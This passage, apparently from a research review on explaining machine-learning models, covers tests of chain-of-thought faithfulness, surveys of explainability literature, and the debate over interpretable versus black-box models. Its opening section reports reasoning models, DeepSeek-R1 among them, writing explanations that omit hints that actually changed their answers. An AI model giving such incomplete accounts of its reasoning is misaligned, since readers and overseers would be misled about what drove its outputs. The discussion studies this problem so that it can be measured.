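Training seems to make some difference. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models, across different types of cue and after allowing for false positives. The paper suggests that the rule-based rewards used in training may encourage this, but this is a guess, because technical documentation was not available for some of the models. Size appears to matter less. In an experiment by Young on 12 reasoning models, cited in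 *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), the training method and model family predicted acknowledgment better than the number of parameters did.

A hint test can show that an explanation left out a hint, but it can't establish that the rest of the reasoning is accurate. It also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. A model that mentions every planted hint could still give a false account of how it worked out an ordinary sum.

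### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* distinguishes between a model mentioning what influenced its answer and the answer depending on the written steps. Researchers can test for dependence by interfering with the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or removed steps and made the model answer anyway. If the answer stays the same, it apparently didn't depend on the missing text.

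A small model that tends to choose answer A will choose it with or without reasoning, which is easily misread as a sign that its reasoning is unfaithful. A 2024 replication corrected for these preferences across three families of models, and small models then looked far less unfaithful. The corrected measure also tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so it may partly measure how capable a model is.

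Another method is to insert a mistake into the chain, such as "36 + 59 = 85". If the model carries on from 85, the written steps are guiding it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and points out that it tests something different from cutting the chain short. Removing steps shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting errors shows whether the reasoning constrains what follows. A model might not need a chain for an easy sum but still copy an error from one.

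The evidence on whether larger models rely more on their reasoning steps seems contradictory. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found that larger models lost much less accuracy, which could mean that they rely less on their steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* concludes that larger models follow their steps more, regardless of further training. Both could be right, because a model that corrects an error gives the same final answer as one that never used the step. Accuracy after an error is therefore a poor measure of reliance unless researchers also check how the model recovered.

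*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found that task difficulty also affects how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. This is plausible, since a model has little use for written steps when it can answer at once, but may be unable to do a long calculation without them. A single faithfulness score for a model can therefore mislead. A developer who tests chain-of-thought on simple sentiment labels learns very little about its role in answering a difficult legal question.

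Other researchers change the model instead of the text. Tutek and colleagues make a model unlearn the content of a reasoning step. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for internal concepts that are active both when the model reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They then remove the shared concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. The drop varied by layer and was largest in the middle-to-late layers. Measures of similarity between the two sets of concepts did not reliably predict its size. As with attention, two things can occur together inside a model without one causing the other.

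However, this method uses the model's direct answer as its reference. If writing out the steps lets a model solve a problem in a new way, the written reasoning could be faithful to that new computation and still share little with the one behind the direct answer. The test is probably most informative for questions the model can answer with or without writing out the steps.

Most of these experiments look for too little dependence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), from November, also considers dependence on the wrong parts of the chain. For any step t, let S be the earlier steps that are enough to justify it, and let R be the rest of the earlier reasoning. The paper's definition of unfaithfulness then amounts to

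I(t; R | S) > 0

This means that R still helps to predict the step once S is known. Suppose a model writes that the review contains "good", that "not" comes directly before it, and that the review is two words long, then answers "negative". The first two steps justify the answer. If changing the third to "five words long" makes the answer "positive", the model's answer depends on the review's length, though its stated argument doesn't. Altering the whole chain would show that the answer depends strongly on it, but wouldn't reveal this fault. To apply the definition, a person or another model must decide which steps are sufficient, and that judgment could be wrong.

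None of these methods can certify in general that a chain of thought is faithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a result by Tanneru and colleagues that faithful chain-of-thought is computationally hard to guarantee.

### Why timing doesn't settle the matter

The advantage of putting an explanation before the answer is that the explanation can influence the answer. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning first and still often left out the hint that had changed its answer. A counterfactual comes after the prediction and doesn't affect it, yet "Without 'not', the score would have been 0.9" is a true statement about the sentiment classifier and is easy to check. When an explanation appears therefore doesn't determine whether it is faithful. Someone choosing between the two should give more weight to how easily they can check the explanation than to whether a survey classifies it as intrinsic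 or post-hoc.

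## Which kinds of explanation dominate the research literature

Two surveys of research on explaining text models differ widely on how common self-explaining methods are. Danilevsky and colleagues classified NLP papers in 2020 and found that 72% used self-explaining methods. Calderon and Reichart counted papers up to 2024 and concluded that only about 7% focused on self-explaining models. Research changed between the two surveys, but the teams also searched for papers in different ways and classified attention weights and written explanations differently.

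### Reclassifying the 2020 survey

Danilevsky and colleagues searched four major NLP conferences from 2013 to 2019 for papers with words such as "explainability" or "transparent" in their titles. They found 107 and dropped 57 that weren't about how a model arrives at its result. At least two reviewers read each of the remaining 50 and gave it one main category, even if it fitted several.

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc | Total |
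|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| Global | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The reviewers' idea of a self-explaining method is close to the weak definition, since the explanation only has to come from information the model produces while making the prediction.

Of the 36 self-explaining papers, 22 explain predictions by scoring the importance of features, mostly with attention weights or gradients. Attention heatmaps are a disputed case. Gradients fit the post-hoc category better, because computing them takes an extra step after the prediction. The survey lists gradients under both categories, so two papers with similar methods could have been put in different categories.

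Moving all 22 papers to the post-hoc side would reverse the result, from 36 against 14 to 14 against 36. That is an upper bound, because some of the 22 use architectures built to provide explanations and probably belong where they are. Moving 11 papers would produce a tie.

The label "self-explaining" is easier to defend for most of the other 14 papers. In seven, the model produces rules, trees or programs that a person can read. One of these is the survey's only global self-explaining paper, in which Pröllochs and colleagues trained a system to learn simple rules for negation. In three more, the model shows the steps that led to its answer. Danilevsky and colleagues still wonder whether a model is explainable if it doesn't show how it came up with its program.

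### Written explanations in a larger count

Calderon and Reichart worked on a much larger scale. They retrieved 14,676 papers from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and had a language model read the titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,009 of the papers as relevant and gave each one a main category. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model's category for 92 of them.

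The table shows seven of the categories for 2015 to 2024. Probing tests whether a network's internal values predict a property of its input, such as a word's grammatical role. Mechanistic interpretability studies what a network's components do. For example, Anthropic traced how Claude adds numbers.

| Main category | NLP (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, including attention | 491 | 200 |
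| Written explanations | 222 | 77 |
| Probing | 168 | 32 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 167 | 9 |
| Self-explaining models | 98 | 25 |
| LIME and SHAP | 65 | 49 |
| Classic models | 9 | 13 |

Self-explaining models account for 123 papers, or 6%. Adding the classic models brings the total to 145, or 7%. That total is a generous estimate of research on transparent models, because the language model was instructed to count random forests and XGBoost as classic, and both often contain too many decision trees for anyone to read.

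Attention-based explanations are classified as post-hoc in this count, although papers on them gave self-explaining methods their lead in 2020. Written explanations are counted separately, so the 7% share for self-explaining methods also excludes 299 papers that Calderon and Reichart class as intrinsic. Including those papers raises the share to 22%.

Written explanations make an even bigger difference in recent papers. Calderon and Reichart give separate figures for papers from 2023 and 2024, divided by whether the abstract mentions a large language model. Their years run from June to June, so the count ends in mid-2024. Adding up their percentages gives these shares:

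| Papers from 2023–24 | Self-explaining and classic models | With written explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| NLP, no large language model | 8% | 19% |
| NLP, large language model | 6% | 36% |
| Other fields, no large language model | 6% | 12% |
| Other fields, large language model | 10% | 59% |

Among papers from other fields that use large language models, self-explaining methods can be either a small minority or a clear majority. The 59% comes from a small sample, about 115 papers judging from the published percentages. It is also something of an upper bound, because the category of written explanations includes those that a model gives after its answer, which are post-hoc. If half of the written explanations came after the answer, the share would be about 35%.

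Within NLP, feature attribution fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while written explanations rose from about 10% to about 25%. The trend is clearer than the exact shares. DeepSeek-R1 and many other reasoning models came out after the count ended, so the share of written explanations may well have grown since.

Calderon and Reichart attribute this growth to better text generation and to convenience, since a user can get a written explanation with a simple prompt. Arguments for self-explaining models probably contributed little. Calderon and Reichart find the rapid adoption concerning because researchers still disagree about whether such explanations are reliable.

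### Machine-learning conferences

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at twelve computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020, covering images, tables and recommendations as well as text. They found 606 papers, of which 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model.

Their broad category for built-in explanations includes transparent models, attention, and networks trained to be sparse, meaning that they use few features or connections. A paper could also belong to several categories, so counts of built-in and post-hoc methods would overlap. As in the 2020 survey, the number of built-in methods would therefore be a poor measure of how many models people could read.

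They found that feature importance was the most common type of explanation, regardless of how attention is classified. It was also the most common in the 2020 survey, where it accounted for 29 of the 50 papers. It comes first in Calderon and Reichart's count too, with feature attribution, LIME and SHAP together making up 40% of their papers.

At the leading machine-learning conferences, though, feature importance is no longer the most common kind of explanation. *Position* reports an analysis of 617 papers on explainability from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which it dates to 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. The researchers checked 25 of the answers and agreed with 22.

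Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31%, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19% and feature attribution at 18%. A paper could count towards more than one topic. The 31% is hard to classify as self-explaining or post-hoc because it includes both concept bottlenecks, which are self-explaining, and sparse autoencoders, which are post-hoc. Sparse autoencoders are post-hoc because they are separate networks that researchers train on an existing model's internal activity, to try to break that activity down into meaningful features.

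One of the other questions asked whether a paper claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and another asked whether it claimed to be mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models. The researchers asked the same questions about papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (NLP).

| Conferences | Interpretable by construction | Post-hoc |
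|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 50% | 25% |
| CVPR 2025 | 38% | 15% |
| ACL 2025 | 30% | 31% |

The figures in the first row are averages over six conferences, including ICLR 2025, and seem to cover a somewhat larger set of papers than the 617. The proportions were still stable, and at each of the six, papers that claimed to study interpretable models outnumbered those that claimed to study post-hoc explanations by more than three to two. At ACL, by contrast, the two were nearly equal, with a difference of one percentage point, or about one paper.

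These figures count what papers claimed, and the question didn't define "interpretable by construction", so a network with an attention layer could qualify if its paper described it that way. This may be why the ACL figure of 30% is so much higher than the 7% from Calderon and Reichart, who had their language model choose one category from a list with definitions. At least a quarter of the papers in the first row claimed neither description, and some of them presumably study what happens inside a network.

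*Position* reports that 77% of these papers mainly propose a new method. Of the 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues included, 312 introduced one. A new self-explaining architecture suits a conference paper better than an ordinary decision tree fitted to a dataset does, so counts of conference papers are better evidence of what researchers invent than of what people use.

### Why the local share varies

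The surveys also differ on scope. In the 2020 survey, 92% of papers explained single predictions (local explanations). In Calderon and Reichart's count of NLP papers, 57.3% did so, while 42.7% explained the model's overall behavior (global explanations).

Much of this difference comes from what each survey covered. Danilevsky and colleagues excluded work on understanding a model's general behaviour, and they say this explains their low count of global explanations. Calderon and Reichart included such work. Of their 1,495 NLP papers, 389 concern probing, mechanistic interpretability or diagnostic sets (collections of test cases for a particular weakness or bias). All three usually describe a model as a whole. Without these papers, the global share would fall to roughly 23%, still well above the earlier survey's 8%.

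The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because it is often unclear from an abstract whether a method is local or global, and the language model frequently returned "unknown". Calderon and Reichart filled many of these gaps with a rule, marking feature attribution and written explanations as local, and probing, mechanistic interpretability and diagnostic sets as global. Before allowing for the unknown answers, the hand check matched the scope labels on 81 of 100 papers, the lowest rate of the four main properties.

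The differences between fields are large enough to remain despite this. Two-thirds of the papers in medicine and psychology used local explanations, while three-quarters of those in neuroscience used global ones. Neuroscientists mostly use probing to compare the internal numbers of language models with recordings of brain activity, and they don't have to explain a single prediction to a patient.

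### What the searches miss

These counts all start from keyword searches, and people who use transparent models often don't use the search terms. Danilevsky and colleagues classified only one of 50 papers as global self-explaining, although NLP developers still used rules and decision trees. They explain that such models are so clearly explainable that authors seldom describe them that way. They suggest that the field is missing an opportunity to test explanation methods on models whose reasoning is known.

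A search for explainable models can miss studies that use interpretable ones. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviews 121 studies that apply machine learning to the care of seriously ill patients, whether or not they try to explain their models. Of these, 34 used models that the review classifies as inherently interpretable, such as logistic regression or decision trees, but 11 of the 34 didn't present this as a form of explainability. If that proportion were typical, a search for explainable models would miss about a third of the studies that use interpretable ones. The review covers only one small medical field, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but searches in other fields probably miss some of these studies too.

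Search terms can also inflate a count. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) looked for scientific papers that use explanations of models to form new hypotheses about nature. It found 56, of which 39 (70%) used SHAP. However, "SHAP" was one of the three search terms. A paper could enter the sample by mentioning SHAP, while a paper that used LIME or a decision tree also had to mention "explainable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". The 70% share therefore doesn't show how popular SHAP is, and *Rule of Thumb* doesn't claim that it does.

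Estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people can vary widely with the search method. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of papers that introduced a method, and *Position* found them in 11%. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 0.7% in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI from Scopus, a research database, and searched their titles and abstracts for signs of human testing. Only 253 papers had any, and 128 of those had tested an explanation on people.

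The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. To pass the second search, an abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "evaluation", "test" or "feedback". The list didn't include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract reported a "user study". Suh and colleagues reasonably argue that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 7%, and all three estimates are low.

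They also found that some researchers didn't test their explanations on people, arguing that they didn't need to because their method was explainable by design. But even when a self-explaining model's design guarantees that the explanation is part of the computation, people may not understand it.

### Different fields, different tools

Among 2023–24 papers that don't use large language models, LIME and SHAP are much more common outside NLP (17.5%) than within it (6.3%). The difference is much smaller among papers that do use large language models (4.3% outside NLP and 3.3% within it).

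Calderon and Reichart think that people outside NLP choose LIME and SHAP largely because the software is familiar, well documented and easy to apply. They call this the wrong reason, since a method designed for text might serve these users better. People outside NLP also show little interest in what goes on inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability makes up 2% of their papers, compared with 11% of NLP papers.

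Post-hoc explanation is even more dominant in medical reviews, which mostly cover studies that apply existing methods. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found that 82.2% used post-hoc methods alone, 5.7% used inherently transparent models, and 12.1% combined the two. Post-hoc methods were less dominant in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), which covers only studies that tested explanations with users. In that review, 51 papers used post-hoc methods, 23 used the model itself to create explanations, and 20 explained the data. SHAP was the most common single method, used in 17 papers.

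The type of data probably explains part of this variation. Pixels make poor features for a transparent model, so researchers who work with scans have few such models to choose from. Researchers who predict infections after surgery can use patient records, which contain features that already mean something to a doctor, such as age or the length of an operation. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* covers 98 models, 62 of them black boxes. More than a third were not, compared with the 6% of cancer-imaging studies that relied on transparent models alone. Among the 47 black-box models with a stated explanation method, 27 used SHAP.

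But the type of data can't fully explain which methods researchers choose, because computer-vision researchers work with images too. At CVPR in 2025, papers that claimed to study models interpretable by construction outnumbered those on post-hoc explanation by more than two to one. In cancer imaging, studies that used only post-hoc methods outnumbered those that used only transparent models by more than fourteen to one. Some of this difference comes from definitions, since a vision researcher can call a network interpretable by construction even if a medical reviewer wouldn't call it transparent, but the difference is probably too large for definitions to explain all of it. Researchers who invent explanation methods and those who apply them to medical scans seem to prefer different kinds, although a survey would count both groups as researchers.

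## The researchers' argument for self-explaining models

The best-known case for self-explaining models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail or parole, organisations should use a model that people can read rather than a black box with an explanation attached.

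Her argument rests on four claims: explanations of a black box are always wrong somewhere, an equally accurate readable model usually exists, people must be able to check a model that makes high-stakes decisions, and black boxes survive partly because secrecy is profitable. The claim about accuracy matters most. If a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to accept even a fairly good explanation of a black box. But a hospital might reasonably choose the black box, despite the faults of its explanations, if the readable model were much less accurate.

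Rudin thinks the right definition of a readable model depends on the field, so she doesn't give a single one. For tables of data she mostly means transparent models, such as short rule lists. For images she also accepts neural networks that meet only the weak definition of self-explaining.

### Explanations that are wrong somewhere

Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

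Rudin also gives a real example of a surrogate that may have misdescribed the model it imitated. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, which US courts use to predict reoffending, by fitting a linear model to its scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not take race as an input. She would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

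One objection is that many explanations don't try to imitate the whole model. Sokol and Vogt point out that a counterfactual accurately describes the model even though it covers only one case. Rudin instead criticizes counterfactuals because a lender doesn't know which of several possible changes would be easiest for the applicant. That problem makes a counterfactual less useful, but not less accurate.

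People simplify transparent models as well. Rudin describes a lending model made of many conditions joined by "or", one of which is a recent missed payment together with a high share of late accounts. Even if the model had hundreds of conditions, a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied to her, since any one is enough for a refusal. This simplification is safe because it comes straight from the model, as does a single path through a large decision tree.

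Rudin is therefore right about surrogates, but her argument doesn't cover every post-hoc method. The impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues later gave a more precise reason for concern about attributions. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) note in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* that people can also deliberately make post-hoc tools give misleading explanations. How much these problems matter depends on what the explanation is used for. A developer looking for bugs can use an explanation that is right nine times out of ten, because she will test whatever it suggests.

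### The Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. She writes that when the data are a well-prepared table of meaningful features, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list.

Her explanation for this is the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set by a threshold ε, the extra error a developer is willing to accept:

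R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models being considered, L is the error and f* is the model with the lowest error. If the best model is wrong about 34% of defendants and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is wrong about at most 35% of them.

Rudin argues that a large and varied Rashomon set probably contains at least one readable model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which simpler models must exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the idea by treating each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assuming that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius δ around some complicated model, that model's simple neighbour is inside the ball, so it must be accurate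 too. A set with room for four separate balls contains at least four simple models.

Both conditions can fail. The Rashomon set may be small, or the simple models may approximate the complicated ones poorly. "Simple" here means that a model belongs to a more restricted class of functions, and such a model can still be hard to understand. For example, a polynomial of degree 5 is simpler than one of degree 10, but few loan applicants could understand either.

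In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains when to expect a large set of similarly good models. Some outcomes are noisy, meaning the inputs don't fully determine them. Two defendants can have identical records, yet only one reoffends. Fine patterns in noisy training data often fail to hold for new cases, so developers have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. Recognizing objects in photographs isn't noisy in this way, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which limits her claim mainly to noisy tabular data.

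*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a practical test for a large Rashomon set. A developer runs several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression, on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a readable model is worth looking for.

Readability can improve accuracy. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from very messy records, some from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team find problems in the data. Correcting those problems significantly improved the predictions. Benchmarks that freeze the data before comparing algorithms can't measure this benefit.

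### COMPAS and the three-rule model

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of an unnecessary black box. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a rule list produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. From records in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model:

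1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared CORELS with COMPAS on ten separate test samples. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the study counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviation across samples was nearly two points, so the two were about equally accurate.

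Both models also wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A readable model isn't automatically fair, but anyone can see that these rules consider only age, sex and prior offences, and can argue about whether they should.

The comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it first appears. Rudin reports that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. CORELS also had the advantage of learning from the same county's records. The case shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret formula with more than 130 inputs, but the best available black box might still have been more accurate than CORELS's three rules. Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning predicted reoffending about as well as readable models did.

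Rudin's second example is a better test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. She and her colleagues instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. It won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

### Newer comparisons on tabular data

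The statistician David Hand found in an early comparison that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision the model is used for.

Newer readable models do better than the ones Hand studied. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, and explainable boosting machines did best. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show whether accuracy and readability conflict. On that question, Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), which compared additive models with black boxes and which they consider strong evidence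 against a conflict. But Billa and colleagues also found that an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as the ordinary method. Its trees were much smaller, though very slightly less accurate.

The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) does include both kinds of model. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces its October 2026 leaderboard, which covers 99 entries on 51 datasets. The table shows the best entry for each of five methods.

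| Method | Elo rating | How far its error could fall |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a large pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, boosted decision trees | 1,410 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. By the same formula, the explainable boosting machine should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset is than the listed method's, on average. If an explainable boosting machine had an error of 0.100, the best method's error would typically be about 0.079.

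Rudin's claim holds up well against the black-box models of 2018. The explainable boosting machine beats random forests, and its error is only a few percent higher than LightGBM's, though LightGBM beats it more often than not. The linear model is much less accurate, but by 2025 Rudin had said that linear models are too simple for many problems and that additive models or optimised trees usually suffice.

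The new neural networks are a more serious challenge. In 2025 Rudin wrote that such networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. The first TabArena results, from the same year, were consistent with this, since LightGBM was only 37 points behind the leading model. By October 2026 the gap had grown to 547 points. The leading models are pretrained on a huge number of tables and apply what they learned to new ones.

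They also do well at predicting credit risk, where the data are noisy and the stakes are high. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared one of them, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, another method based on boosted trees. TabPFN-3 was more accurate on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 about how much lenders lose when they do. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and CatBoost isn't a readable model. Still, a lender could now plausibly say that it would lose some accuracy by using a readable model, which was harder to argue in 2018.

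An average over many datasets can hide large differences between them. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three black boxes with three readable models, including its own neural network with interpretable features, on seven datasets. XGBoost, a black box based on boosted trees, beat every readable model on six of them. The best readable model was within 0.02 of XGBoost's F1 score on five of those six and 0.06 behind on the other. The choice of readable model mattered more. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, compared with 0.96 for the interpretable network and 0.97 for XGBoost. A developer who compared XGBoost only with logistic regression could have wrongly concluded that the problem needed a black box.

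Results from simulated data need more caution. Laub and colleagues designed an additive neural network for insurance pricing, and on simulated claims it matched or beat most of the black-box models in the comparison. But they had generated the claims from a formula that sums the effects of single features and pairs of features, which is the structure their model assumes.

Researchers are also trying to make the new pretrained models more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last stage of one such model so that it predicts with a weighted average of known outcomes. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction. Average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.9%, compared with 83.3% for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network that measures how similar borrowers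 are remains opaque, so this model is self-explaining only in the weak sense.

### Images, text and language models

For images, Rudin relies on neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, the network might match the bird's head to that of one clay-colored sparrow and its throat to that of another. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. As with the loan model above, people can see what the network compared but not why it scored the two throats as similar.

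Large language models are even harder to make readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train ones that people can read. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each unit is connected to a huge number of others. The researchers forced most of the connection weights to zero during training, so each unit has only a few connections for a person to follow. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do a given simple task.

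The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that task, which is good evidence that the model used it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) found that people can also explain many of the remaining weights one at a time. The same wasn't true of the dense models in the study.

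A sparse model needs far more computing than a dense model of the same ability. The experiments therefore use small models and simple tasks, and no one is close to building a readable model on the scale of Claude. The OpenAI researchers also trained "bridges", which translate between the internal numbers of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. This may be the more practical use of sparse models. But a sparse model trained to understand an existing dense model is a post-hoc explanation, which raises the usual question of how closely the two models agree.

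Another approach is to give a language model a concept bottleneck, which is easiest to imagine for a narrow task like classifying reviews. A general-purpose model would need concepts for everything people write about, and an incomplete list would cause the same problems it caused with the bird photographs.

Rudin now seems to accept that readable models aren't yet an option here. She co-wrote *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), the position paper whose surveys of researchers and conference papers came up earlier. The paper favors readable models where they are feasible. But it also states that nobody knows how to build many modern models, including large language models, in a readable form, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them.

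In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* (2025), Swamy and colleagues agree with Rudin that post-hoc tools are unreliable, mainly because different tools often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They want neural networks designed to be interpretable, rather than a return to decision trees and linear models. The explanations should be accurate, consistent, understandable, immediate and possible to act on. One of the two approaches they propose is adaptive routing, in which a network uses only some of its parts for each input, so that a person has less to examine.

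This would avoid much of the accuracy loss that comes with classic models, but it also gives up some of what makes Rudin's argument strong. When a model consists of three rules about age and prior offences, readers can see everything it uses. A neural network with a readable stage can still use information that the stage doesn't show, as the research on concept leakage found.

### Whether people can use a readable model

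Rudin gives several reasons why people need to read a model that makes high-stakes decisions. One is that a judge often has information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to consider it separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Anyone who read the three rules from CORELS would see at once that they don't include the current charge.

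Another reason is that longer questionnaires are more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three answers. This is a good argument for short models, though a published model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

But being able to read a model doesn't guarantee better judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people saw how the model calculated them. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions, but they didn't follow them any more closely. People who saw the calculation were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently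 because they had too much information to take in.

In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) got results more favourable to Rudin. He asked 400 adults in France, in four groups of 100, to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group received no explanation. Another saw a points system taken from a logistic regression, including the number of points needed for approval. The other two received explanations of a neural network's decision, one as Shapley scores and the other as counterfactuals for the loan's size and length. The two models were about equally accurate, and each used six facts about the applicant.

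Everyone then answered two questions on each of three topics: which facts had counted for or against them, how to change the application to improve their chances, and what would happen if other facts were different. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two on each topic.

| Explanation | What counted | How to change the application | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
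| Points system | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley scores | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The points system was clearly the best for deciding what to change in the application and for predicting other cases. Shapley scores were the best for learning which factors had counted, which is what they are meant to show. But they hardly helped people decide what to change, even though people who saw them felt better able to do so than people who saw nothing. Counterfactuals made people worse at predicting other cases, perhaps because they focused attention on the loan's size and length.

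A points system with six facts fits on one page, and the people who saw it could look up most of the answers. That is a fair advantage for a transparent model, but it would shrink as the model grew. The two studies also differ in that John-Mathews asked whether people understood the algorithm, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also asked whether they made better estimates with its help. This difference matters because a person can understand a model well and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

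Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, because someone still has to draw the right conclusions from what the model shows. Rudin could reply that her argument doesn't depend on ordinary users. In New York, power engineers found the problems, and they had time to study the model before anyone relied on it.

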